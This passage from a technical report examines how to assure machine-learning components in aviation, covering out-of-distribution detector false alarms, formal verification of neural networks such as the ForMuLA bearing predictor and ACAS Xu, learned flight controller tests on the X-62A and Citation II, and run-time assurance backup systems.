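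Detection delay also depends on how the threshold is set. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares detectors on simulated control tasks. The detector that best separated abnormal from normal behaviour took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal runs. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used looser thresholds, which flagged about 5% of normal steps. With these, a detector based on time-series features took 39 steps to raise an alarm. At ten steps a second, a 5% rate would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour.

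### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a detector for the airspeed estimator flags only 0.1% of normal windows, far fewer than the detectors in these experiments flagged. The estimator processes 36,000 windows an hour, so the crew would get 36 false alarms an hour.

Now suppose that one window in 100,000 is truly unfamiliar and the detector catches 99% of those. Out of 100 million windows, 1,000 are unfamiliar and 990 of them cause an alarm. The other 99,999,000 windows cause about 100,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

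990 / (990 + 99,999) ≈ 1%

Even if the detector caught every unfamiliar window, still only about 1% of its alarms would be real, because that share depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate and on how rare the real cases are. For the same reason, a detector's record on ALFA, where about one window in six is faulty, greatly overstates how often its alarms would be real in ordinary service.

The usual remedy is to require several alarms in a row. Sánchez and colleagues propose five, which means waiting at least four more flights if the engine gives one reading per flight. The taxiing system by He and Schumann switches to another network only after image quality has been poor for 10 seconds.

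How much this helps depends on whether false alarms cluster. If the detector flags 0.1% of normal windows and false alarms were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. But the estimator's windows overlap almost completely, so a false alarm will probably continue into the next window. The table compares independent false alarms with ones that have a 90% chance of continuing, both at the 0.1% rate. Each unbroken run counts as one alarm. The last column gives the average time to detect a lasting problem, assuming the detector catches 99% of unfamiliar windows and its misses are independent.

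| Alarms required in a row | False alarms, if independent | False alarms, if 90% continue | Average time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 an hour | 3.6 an hour | 0.1 s |
| 3 | One in 28,000 hours | 2.9 an hour | 0.3 s |
| 10 | Practically none | 1.4 an hour | 1.1 s |
| 50 | Practically none | One in 48 hours | 6.5 s |
| 100 | Practically none | One in 9,400 hours | 17 s |

The detection time grows faster than the number of alarms required, because a single missed window restarts the count. Whether 17 seconds is acceptable depends on the problem. A maintenance team can wait for days, but on flight 447 the displayed speed was wrong for 29 seconds, and the nose rose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds.

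Real problems also span consecutive windows. If each one lasts 29 seconds, or 290 windows, then one unfamiliar window in 100,000 means about one event every 800 hours. If the detector must flag 50 windows before raising an alarm, about 6% of alarms would be real. If it must flag 100, about 90% would be real, but roughly one event in ten would end before the detector had flagged 100 windows.

These figures depend heavily on the 90% chance that a false alarm continues. If that chance were 99%, requiring 100 in a row would still leave one false alarm every 7.5 hours. Engineers therefore have to use recorded flights to measure how long false alarms last, and they need thousands of hours of normal flight to confirm a rate of one in 9,400 hours. Airlines have such recordings, so the false-alarm rate is much easier to establish than the detection rate.

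### Cases that nobody thought of

To measure a detection rate, researchers must choose examples of unfamiliar inputs. Dario and colleagues tested fog, blur, frost, brightness and noise. Their results are evidence about those five conditions, but a detector is most needed for inputs that nobody thought to test.

A detector trained only on normal data may not fully avoid this problem. It doesn't need examples of faults, but its designers still choose what it measures, usually with particular faults in mind. Khushiyant's method relied on vibration between 80 and 150 cycles a second, where propeller damage shows up. With such features included, a window of data from a damaged propeller scored higher than one from a healthy propeller about 86% of the time, compared with about 66% for simpler statistics such as averages. The features were a sensible choice for damaged blades, but these results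 are little evidence that the method would detect a fault that appears at other frequencies.

Some faults also look normal. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combined explicit rules with a group of models trained without labelled faults. The combination caught 94% of anomalies on average, but only 68% of actuator faults. On their own, the models detected very few of the anomalies in one wind case and one sensor case, where the readings resembled ordinary flight. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these but cause more false alarms.

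One approach is to limit the inputs by design so that unusual ones cannot reach the network. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes work at DLR on a formal, machine-readable description of the ODD. The description is used to generate test scenarios inside the ODD and along its edges, and to monitor the limits in operation. This approach is strong for a collision-avoidance network with a handful of inputs, but weaker for a predictor that takes a window of 1,200 numbers, which tests can cover only sparsely. It also does not address quantities missing from the inputs, such as ice. Tight limits also make the predictor unavailable more often, as the stall-warning rule would have done on flight 447.

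Physical checks are a useful addition because they don't depend on the cause of the problem. EASA looks for possible spoofing by finding aircraft whose successive reported positions would require an impossible speed. This check works against spoofing that makes the position jump, whatever the method, but would miss an attacker who shifts the position slowly.

Developers can also test on withheld failure types. For example, they could choose the features and the threshold using engine and aileron faults, then measure detection on rudder faults that played no part in the design. Khushiyant and TGTV held out flights instead, which is a less fair test because other flights with the same kind of fault can remain in the training set. However, there are few failure types to withhold, and some have few examples. ALFA has only two elevator faults, and catching both would show with 95% confidence only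 that the detection rate for such faults is above 22%. If a detector caught all of five withheld types, the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development processes would give a 6/7 chance of catching a sixth. That estimate assumes the sixth type is like the first five, but the developers had thought of those five, and a type they did not foresee may be different.

Aircraft in service will eventually encounter conditions that nobody anticipated, but developers can use these cases only if someone records them. A presentation at a workshop hosted by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, showed that pilots reported only 2.6% to 8.1% of detected satellite-navigation interference events each month between December 2025 and May 2026 (ICAO, 2026). A developer who labelled flights from pilot reports alone would mark most affected flights as normal, and a detector trained on those labels would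 learn to treat interference as normal.

An applicant can still claim credit for a detector, provided the safety assessment allows for types of unfamiliar input that the developers did not list. Suppose one flight in 1,000 has unfamiliar inputs, 80% of those flights involve listed types, and the detector catches 90% of the listed types and none of the others. Unfamiliar inputs would then go undetected on 28 flights in 100,000. Raising the detection rate for listed types to 99% would only reduce that to about 21, because 20 of the 28 flights involve unlisted types. The estimate depends mostly on the 20% share of unlisted types, which tests on listed types cannot measure.

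## Mathematical proofs about a trained network

Testing a predictor on known kinds of unfamiliar input does not show how it behaves on kinds nobody listed. A mathematical proof can cover both, because it applies to every input in a defined set. A static network is a fixed formula, so a program called a verifier can sometimes prove a statement about its output for infinitely many inputs.

An engineer gives the verifier a trained network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y. The claim to prove is

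f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X

The verifier may prove the claim, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside Y), or run out of time. For the airspeed estimator, X could be every window whose accelerations are all within 1% of those in one recorded window, and Y could be every speed within 2 knots of the estimate for that recorded window.

### Working out the bounds by hand

An invented network with two neurons is small enough to verify on paper. It takes one sensor reading x, between 0 and 10, and outputs a correction y in knots:

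a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 5)

y = a − b

The requirement is that y never exceeds 8 knots. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity, one step at a time. If x is between 0 and 10, a is between 0 and 10 and b is between 0 and 5. The highest possible y therefore seems to be 10 − 0 = 10, and the lowest 0 − 5 = −5.

These bounds allow a correction of 10 knots, so they neither prove nor disprove the requirement. They are too loose because the method treats a and b as if they could vary separately. The neuron a reaches 10 only when x is 10, and b is then 5, so the correction is 5 knots. The true range of y is 0 to 5.

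One remedy is to split the range of x and calculate the bounds again for each piece.

| Range of x | a | b | Bounds on y | Result for a limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 5 | −5 to 10 | Inconclusive, so split |
| 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 | 0 to 5 | Proved |
| 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | Inconclusive, so split |
| 5 to 7.5 | 5 to 7.5 | 0 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 7.5 | Proved |
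| 7.5 to 10 | 7.5 to 10 | 2.5 to 5 | 2.5 to 7.5 | Proved |

The three proved pieces cover the whole range, so the requirement holds. If the limit were 4 knots, x = 6 would be a counterexample, because it gives a correction of 5 knots. A limit of exactly 5 knots would also hold, but this method could never prove it, because the upper bound for any piece of width w above x = 5 is 5 + w. The verifier would keep splitting pieces until it ran out of time.

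Better verifiers track how the quantities are related. When x is above 5, y = x − (x − 5) = 5, so no splitting is needed. Verifiers for larger networks combine such relationships with splitting, and they can also split on whether a neuron's output is zero or positive. With 300 neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states, or about 10⁹⁰. Most neurons usually stay in one state across a small input set, so verification is often still feasible.

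Results from an annual competition show how much splitting contributes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) included a deliberately basic verifier, SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without splitting. On one set of aviation networks, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties. The best verifiers, which do split, proved all 139.

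### The bearing predictor in the ForMuLA project

The main aviation study of such proofs is ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace. The test case in its April 2023 report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, is a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life (RUL) of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Ground staff use the estimates to plan maintenance. The network's input is a window of readings from the sensors that monitor the bearing.

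The team used statistical methods to check the quality of the data and formal methods (mathematical proof applied to software and hardware) to check the network's behaviour. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists the properties as stability, robustness and monotonicity. Stability concerns small disturbances around training examples, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the ODD. Monotonicity means that the output moves in the expected direction when an input changes. For example, if the vibration from a bearing rises and nothing else changes, the bearing's estimated remaining life should not increase.

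EASA and Collins concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several key objectives in EASA's guidance, but they recommended no particular tool. They found that the tools needed further development to handle networks with many inputs. EASA's involvement makes the agency more likely to accept such evidence, but EASA did not approve the bearing predictor through this project.

Collins also turned the case into a public benchmark, Collins-RUL-CNN, which first appeared in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). It contains three convolutional networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, each taking 400 to 800 numbers as input. Collins proposed three kinds of property, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

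| Property | What changes | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, which Cofer would call stability | 2 to 16 inputs, by 5% to 40% | The estimate moves by no more than 20 hours |
| Monotonicity | Inputs shift by 5% to 20% in one direction | More vibration never raises the estimate |
| If-then | Inputs take any value in given ranges | With low vibration and normal temperature, the estimate is above 100 hours |

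The first two kinds of proof are local, meaning each applies only around one recorded window. A script picks the windows at random from the test data.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that six verifiers solved all 62 cases, proving 39 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 23. In 2026, seven verifiers solved all 62, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The split probably changed because the script picked different windows. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in both years, took about a second per proof in 2026 and less than half a second per counterexample. Some other verifiers took around ten seconds per proof.

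At one second per proof, engineers could check stability around 10,000 recorded windows in under three hours. The airspeed estimator has more inputs than these networks but fewer weights, so local proofs about it should be feasible too.

The counterexamples give engineers specific windows to examine, but they don't show that the bearing predictor is unsafe, since a 40% change in a reading may be far larger than any real sensor error. The proofs are also narrower than the score of 62 out of 62 suggests. If each of the "perturbed inputs" is a single number in the window, the proofs allow at most 16 of at least 400 numbers to change, or at most 4%, but a badly calibrated vibration sensor would change every reading it supplied.

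Proofs take longer when every input can vary. Ladner and colleagues describe a test in which every pixel of an image could change slightly, using six convolutional networks trained to withstand such disturbances. With up to 1,000 seconds per case, α,β-CROWN reached no answer in 2,994 of 60,000 cases, or 5%. Networks trained for larger disturbances were also less accurate. One design classified 84% of ordinary images correctly when trained for small disturbances, but 57% when trained for disturbances four times as large.

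### The ACAS Xu networks

The historical benchmark for verifiers comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its very large table of advisories. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the possible turn advisories, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

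The benchmark has ten properties. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 cases. Early verifiers took between seconds and days per case, and some cases never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per case, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each.

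Counterexamples can reveal unintended behaviour. Cofer describes how Collins used the verifier Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. As expected, the network always turned the aircraft away from another flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres. But Collins found that the network did not turn the aircraft away from an approaching one at the minimum allowed distance. Random tests could easily miss a fault like this if it appeared only in a narrow range of positions.

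Proving ten properties is much easier than proving that a network always gives the same advice as the table it replaced. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that researchers have proved selected properties of such networks but have not used formal verification to show full agreement. Its approach, the Safety Net, starts from a requirement that the network and table agree over a complete grid of inputs. A grid with five inputs and 20 values for each has 3.2 million points, and a computer can run the network on all of them. This check covers every input the network can receive if the system first rounds each input to a grid point.

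### Recurrent networks and transformers

In a recurrent network, looseness in the bounds on the hidden state can grow with every step. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, each between −1 and 1, and the network rotates the pair by 45 degrees at every step. Rotation doesn't change the size of the set of possible states, but interval bounds enclose the set in an upright square, and each rotation makes that square √2 times as wide. The square is 32 times too wide after ten steps and about 10¹⁵ times too wide after the 100 steps of the airspeed window, which makes the bounds useless. Verifiers that track the relationship between the two numbers avoid this growth for a pure rotation, but a real network also applies a nonlinear function at each step, which brings some of the looseness back.

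If the state carries over from one window to the next, the verifier has no fixed number of steps to analyse. Engineers would need to find a set of states and prove that it contains the starting state and that no allowed input can take the network out of it. By induction, a property that holds for the whole set would then hold for as long as the inputs stay within their limits. Such a set is hard to find because it must be large enough that the network never leaves it and small enough to guarantee accurate outputs.

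Proofs about transformers are difficult because transformers multiply uncertain quantities by each other. Suppose a query and a key both equal the same reading x, between −1 and 1. Their product is x², which is between 0 and 1, but interval bounds give −1 to 1. The airspeed window needs 10,000 comparisons between rows, each built from such products. The network then uses exponentials and a division to convert the results into weights. These functions are curved, whereas each neuron in the bearing networks follows one of two straight lines.

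According to their developers, the verifiers α,β-CROWN and PyRAT accept both recurrent networks and transformers, and NNV accepts recurrent networks. But the organisers' overview of the 2026 competition benchmarks includes no recurrent networks, so the competition provides little evidence of how well the verifiers handle them.

Verifiers have produced results for transformers, but on very small ones that classify images. The two networks have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. Each case allows every pixel to change by up to 1/255 of its range. In 2025, the best verifier proved 125 of 200 cases within 100 seconds each. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123, while a verifier called ACT returned "proved" for all 200.

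ACT's result could be a large advance or an error, and this benchmark can hardly show which. Its designers warn that it may not reveal wrong proofs. They removed the cases with easily found counterexamples, so a verifier that returned "proved" every time would probably not be caught. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier case in which a version of Marabou could rule out counterexamples on these networks where its developers expected some to exist.

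For an applicant who needs proofs, this is a reason to choose a convolutional network over a transformer of similar accuracy. Some other models may be even easier to prove properties about. Henry and colleagues designed their engine-life model, which keeps no state, so that a solver could check its rules exactly. The properties they list include monotonicity of the estimated life, but they did not run a solver, so these properties remain unproved.

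### Proving a limit on the error

A stable and monotonic network can still give estimates that are far from the truth. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a method proposed by Collins for proving a limit on this error. The method is an alternative to statistical generalisation bounds, which hold only with a stated confidence. Engineers divide the input space into regions and use a verifier to try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where the proof fails, they sample or generate more data and divide the region further. Collins demonstrated the method on a network used for an avionics function.

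The verifier can calculate only what the network outputs, so to limit the error, engineers also need to know how much the correct answer varies within each region. Suppose the correct answer is 50 at a sampled point and stays within 1 of that throughout the region. If the verifier proves that the output stays between 48 and 52, the error cannot exceed 3. For a network that copies a trusted algorithm, engineers can often work out how much the correct answer varies from the algorithm itself. For bearing life they usually can't, because nobody knows exactly how fast the true remaining life changes with the sensor readings.

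The number of regions also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 regions, which would take about 28 hours to check at one second each. Dividing each of the airspeed estimator's 1,200 inputs into just two parts gives about 10³⁶¹ regions. Clavière therefore restricts the method to networks with a few well-defined, bounded inputs.

Cofer similarly distinguishes simple networks from complex ones. He argues that a small network with a few bounded sensor inputs could eventually support functions up to DAL A. The developer would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour, using formal proofs, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. He thinks complex networks cannot yet meet those objectives. EASA's initial limits exclude DAL A and B in any case. Most sequence predictors would count as complex, since even a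 modest window contains hundreds of numbers.

### Whether the property is the right one

A network that outputs 230 knots for every window is perfectly stable, and it passes any monotonicity test that only forbids movement in the wrong direction. Proofs of stability therefore have to be combined with evidence of accuracy, and the error on recorded data has to be added to the change a disturbance can cause. If the estimate is 9 knots off on a recorded window, and the proof only shows that a disturbance moves it by at most 2 knots, the total error could be 11 knots, which exceeds the 10-knot limit.

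Some properties that seem right hold only under certain conditions. More vibration usually means more wear, but a bearing also vibrates more when the engine runs faster. Requiring that the estimated life never rise with vibration is therefore sensible only if speed stays constant. If engineers leave out that condition, the verifier may report correct behaviour as a counterexample, and retraining the network to remove that behaviour would make the predictor worse.

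### Whether the input set matches flight

The usual input set lets each number vary independently within its own range, so it includes windows that cannot occur. For example, it allows an accelerometer reading to jump between the bottom and top of its range every tenth of a second. A counterexample built from such jumps may pose no threat in service, and engineers can waste time on it. A proof over this set is still valid, but it is harder to obtain because it must also cover the impossible windows.

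The set may also exclude windows that do occur. A calibration error shifts all 100 readings of a channel by the same amount, which a proof about 16 changed inputs does not cover. Engineers could represent the error as one unknown added to every reading, which would be more realistic and easier to verify than 100 separate unknowns. The 2026 competition adopted a new property format that can express linear relationships, which should make realistic sets easier to describe.

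Even a large number of local proofs leaves most of the ODD uncovered. If engineers prove stability within 1% of each of 10,000 recorded windows, the proofs cover a new window only when all 1,200 of its numbers are within 1% of the corresponding numbers in a single recorded window. Windows from a flight through different turbulence would almost never be that close. The proofs also do not account for ice on the wing, which none of the inputs measures.

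### Whether the aircraft runs the network that was verified

Many verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the two-neuron example, y never exceeds 5 when b has a weight of 1. If rounding for the flight computer changes that weight to 0.99, then y = 10 − 0.99 × 5 = 5.05 at x = 10, so a proof for a limit of 5 no longer holds, though a proof for a limit of 8 still would. Engineers can therefore leave a margin or verify the rounded network itself. The new property format can also refer to two networks, so a verifier could compare the versions before and after rounding.

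The order of calculations can also affect a network's output. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce slightly different outputs on different hardware, and so break the property on one machine but not another. In 2026, the organisers checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software, which makes the results repeatable but doesn't show what a flight computer would calculate.

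*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the aviation software standard DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 opened certification to formal methods, with an emphasis on sound ones, which never report a false property as true. A proof about a program's source code does not automatically apply to the compiled version. Similarly, an applicant would have to show that a proof about the network also holds for the code in the aircraft, including the software that scales the inputs.

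The verifier may also contain mistakes. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 cases and had one answer marked incorrect. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved and none marked incorrect, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. NeuralSAT came fourth with 2,637 solved and 94 marked incorrect. The incorrect answers include missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs.

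An applicant could run several verifiers and compare the results, but the verifiers may share methods and software libraries, so they could make the same mistakes. A stronger solution is for the verifier to produce a proof that a small separate program can check. Engineers would then need to trust only the checker. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs eventually, but did not in 2026.

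### Whether safe windows add up to a safe flight

If a property is proved for every window in a set, and every window of a flight belongs to that set, then the property holds throughout the flight. Unlike a conclusion drawn from a test score, this one doesn't depend on whether errors are independent. But it covers only properties of single windows. The bearing predictor could meet its local stability and monotonicity requirements on each of three successive windows and still estimate 400 hours, then 250, then 390, a sequence of little use to a maintenance planner.

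Engineers could require that successive estimates differ by no more than a set amount. The verifier would then analyse two copies of the network on overlapping windows. For the airspeed estimator, two successive windows contain 101 different rows, or 1,212 numbers, which is only slightly more inputs than in the original problem. Proving a limit on drift over an hour would be much harder, because the verifier would have to analyse 36,000 copies.

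When the output controls the aircraft, a proof must cover the aircraft's motion as well as the network, because each command affects the next window. In ACAS Xu, for example, a network may give acceptable advice at every moment, but whether the aircraft avoid each other also depends on how quickly they turn and what the other aircraft does. The verifier therefore needs a model of the motion, and any error in that model carries over into the proof. Verifiers such as CORA and NNV can analyse a network and a motion model together, but their bounds can loosen with every step of the flight, as they do for a recurrent network.

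## Learned controllers and independent backup systems

When a network controls an aircraft, or a forecasting program uses each prediction as its next input, the model's errors affect its later inputs. An error that would be harmless on its own can therefore grow.

### How errors grow in feedback

Suppose a network predicts an aircraft's state a tenth of a second ahead, and a program repeats this to look ten seconds ahead. Let ε be the largest error that the network adds in one step, and let L be the most by which a step can multiply an error already present. If eₖ is the error after k steps, then

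eₖ₊₁ ≤ L · eₖ + ε

Starting from a correct state, the error is at most ε after one step and ε + Lε after two. After k steps it is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the sum is simply kε.

| Steps | L = 0.95 | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8ε | 10ε | 13ε |
| 100 | 20ε | 100ε | 2,600ε |
| 1,000 | 20ε | 1,000ε | 3 × 10²² ε |

If each step adds at most 0.1 knots of error to a speed forecast, the limit on the total error after ten seconds is about 2 knots for L = 0.95 and 261 knots for L = 1.05. The 261-knot limit is useless because the airspeed estimator's whole ODD spans 230 knots.

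These are worst cases, in which every error is in the same direction. If the errors were independent, with mean zero and standard deviation ε, the typical error after 100 steps would be about 3ε for L = 0.95 and 410ε for L = 1.05. Real errors tend to persist from step to step, so actual growth probably lies between the independent and worst-case results.

Engineers can take L from the aircraft's real dynamics or from the network. If they take it from the real dynamics, ε has to hold at every state the forecast reaches, including states that no flight recorded. If they take it from the network, ε only has to hold along real flights, where they can measure it. Taking L from the network doesn't help with a controller, because the controller's commands determine which states the real aircraft reaches.

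### Stability and what a proof assumes

An aircraft and its controller are stable together if small disturbances stay small. Imagine an aircraft whose pitch deviation x grows by 5% every tenth of a second unless a command u corrects it:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.05xₜ + uₜ

If the network commands u = −0.10x, the factor drops from 1.05 to 0.95, and a deviation halves in about 1.4 seconds. If it commands only −0.04x, the factor is 1.01, and the deviation doubles every 7 seconds. The two commands differ by 6% of the deviation, which could easily have little effect on a test score from recorded flights if most of the recorded deviations were small.

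Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the desired state and decreases at every step from any other state. For the stable network, x² works because each step reduces it to about 90% of its previous value. For a real learned controller, a verifier has to show that the quantity decreases from every other state in some region around the desired one. Researchers have proved this for small static networks. The proofs assume that the equations of motion are right, that the sensors report the full state on time, and that the aircraft starts inside the region.

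For controllers that keep learning, proofs usually establish only that the tracking error and the changing weights stay within limits. They commonly assume that the designers know which way each control surface moves the aircraft. In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe the theory of stability margins for adaptive control as limited and report that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in US airspace.

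The team's own substitute was a search program that varied the simulated aircraft's balance, inertia and control effectiveness (the last by up to 10% either way) to find the combination the controller handled worst. The engineers then retuned the controller for that case. This kind of search can find a bad combination but can't prove that no worse one exists. The team did not check the controller against its requirements for turbulence, engine failure or handling qualities.

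Another approach is to put a conventional controller beside the learned one. *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft* describes a design for the Cessna Citation X that combines a neural network, which adapts in flight, with a fixed-gain controller intended to ensure stability.

### Learned controllers in flight

In the mid-2000s, NASA flew a neural adaptive controller on the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter. In one series of tests, reported in 2007, software held one movable tail surface still to imitate a failure, and pilots flew in formation with and without the network's corrections. The corrections generally improved the pitch response, but in roll the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's inputs and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. A stability proof for the network and the aircraft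 alone would not have covered this, because the pilot was also part of the feedback loop.

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. Machine-learning agents first controlled it in early December 2022, according to *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, when the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.

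The teams reduced the risk before and during these flights. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a build-up from software simulation to simulation with the real hardware and then to live flight. One team trained a liquid time-constant network, a type of recurrent network, and had it flying within six months. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that in the air the agents flew defensive manoeuvres before offensive ones. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent independently, but never had to during the dogfights.

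The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds. Pai's taxiing example allows a pilot three seconds to react, so the pilots could not have relied on the disengage switch at that distance and would have had to judge the agent's path earlier.

The flights show that a learned controller can take a fighter through violent manoeuvres, but they are weak evidence of a low failure rate. Even 21 flights without a disengagement would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 13% of such flights need one. The model also changed between flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight.

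Saab announced in June 2025 that Centaur, an AI agent from the company Helsing, had controlled a Gripen E fighter on three flights with a pilot aboard.

The test closest to airline flying used a Cessna Citation II, a business jet certified under the European rules for large aeroplanes. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 trials flown in November 2022 and August 2023. The controller started each trial with no information about the aircraft. For about 20 seconds, a program moved the control surfaces in a set pattern while the controller learned how the aircraft responded. The controller then had to follow automatically generated commands for pitch or roll rate, one axis at a time.

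| Method | Trials | Trials that met the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Learn first, then fix the parameters | 10 | 5 |
| Keep learning throughout | 11 | 11 |

In two of the failed trials, the controller's model of the aircraft had the effect of the elevator backwards. In the invented pitch example, a command of the right size but the wrong sign changes the factor from 0.95 to 1.15, so a deviation grows sixteenfold in two seconds. In two other failed trials, the aircraft drifted away from level flight, in one case because the learning phase was too short.

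Continuous learning looks much better in the table, but all of its trials came after the engineers had learned from the earlier ones. With 11 successes in 11 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 24%. The trials also stayed within limits on airspace, airspeed and duration that the team had set with pilots and technicians. For the tests with landing gear or flaps extended, the pilots changed the configuration and trimmed the aircraft before engaging the controller. The results are evidence that the controller can learn several configurations, but not that it can cope with a sudden failure during a manoeuvre.

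### How run-time assurance works

Software can also do the job that the safety pilots did in these tests. In run-time assurance, an independent monitor watches a less trusted function and hands control to a trusted backup when a safety limit is threatened. The main standard for this is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, from the standards organisation ASTM, which lists the 2021 edition as active. The committee wrote it for uncrewed aircraft, though it may apply to some parts of crewed ones.

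The arrangement works in the following order:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data, for example by comparing related measurements.
2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the learned function's commands, with a trigger threshold.
3. If the threshold is crossed, the monitor selects a recovery function and a switch passes that function's commands to the aircraft.
4. The recovery function keeps the aircraft inside its safety limit and, where possible, brings it back to normal conditions.
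5. The monitor may then return control to the learned function.

The threshold has to come before the safety limit, with enough room between them for the recovery. Suppose a learned controller must not descend below a certain altitude, and it is descending at 50 feet per second. The monitor and switch take one second to act, and the backup then pulls up with an acceleration of 8 feet per second squared, about a quarter of gravity. The height needed is

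50 × 1 + 50²/(2 × 8) ≈ 206 feet

At 100 feet per second, the same recovery needs 725 feet. A fixed threshold 300 feet above the limit would be more than enough for the slower descent but far too low for the faster one, so the threshold has to depend on the rate of descent. The calculation also assumes that this rate stays constant during the first second. If the learned controller pushes the nose down during that second, accelerating the aircraft downward at a quarter of gravity, the slower descent needs 264 feet.

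ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They must also establish the arrangement's coverage, which is the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one recovery function can deal with it. If a monitor works at any speed but the only recovery manoeuvre needs at least 150 knots, the arrangement provides no protection at 140 knots.

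One monitor may not be enough. NASA built its Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture on the 2017 edition of F3269 and added multiple monitors. Its list of collision threats includes terrain, other aircraft and weather. A terrain monitor might command a climb while a traffic monitor commands a descent, so ASTM requires an arbitrator that chooses one recovery function when monitors conflict.

An independent backup system already protects human pilots on US Air Force F-16s. The automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and takes control only when impact is imminent. ASTM describes the pilot as the "unassured function" in this arrangement.

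### A backup that takes over gradually

A sudden switch can disturb the flight or end a useful manoeuvre. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system on the X-62A that blends in the backup's commands instead:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

Many times a second, the software simulates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately began the backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from danger. The smallest safety margin along that path is h. The backup's share of control is λ = e^(−βh), where β sets how late the backup takes over. If β is 0.01 per foot, the backup has less than 1% of control when h is 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and all of it at zero.

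A theorem guarantees that the blended commands keep the aircraft inside the safe region. The supervised controller's commands don't have to be sensible, but they must change smoothly with the aircraft's state, a condition most neural networks satisfy. However, the guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point, with no angle of attack and no wind.

In September 2024, the team flew 14 test points over five flights. The backup system supervised a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and it turned away from a forbidden area. It exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real control system responds in a more complicated way than the model. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed gently as control passed between the pilot and the backup. The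 backup also began intervening relatively far from the floor.

Singletary and colleagues mention rapid losses of speed in some tests and suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to help prevent them. An aircraft could therefore stay within every limit in the software while approaching a danger the designers had not accounted for.

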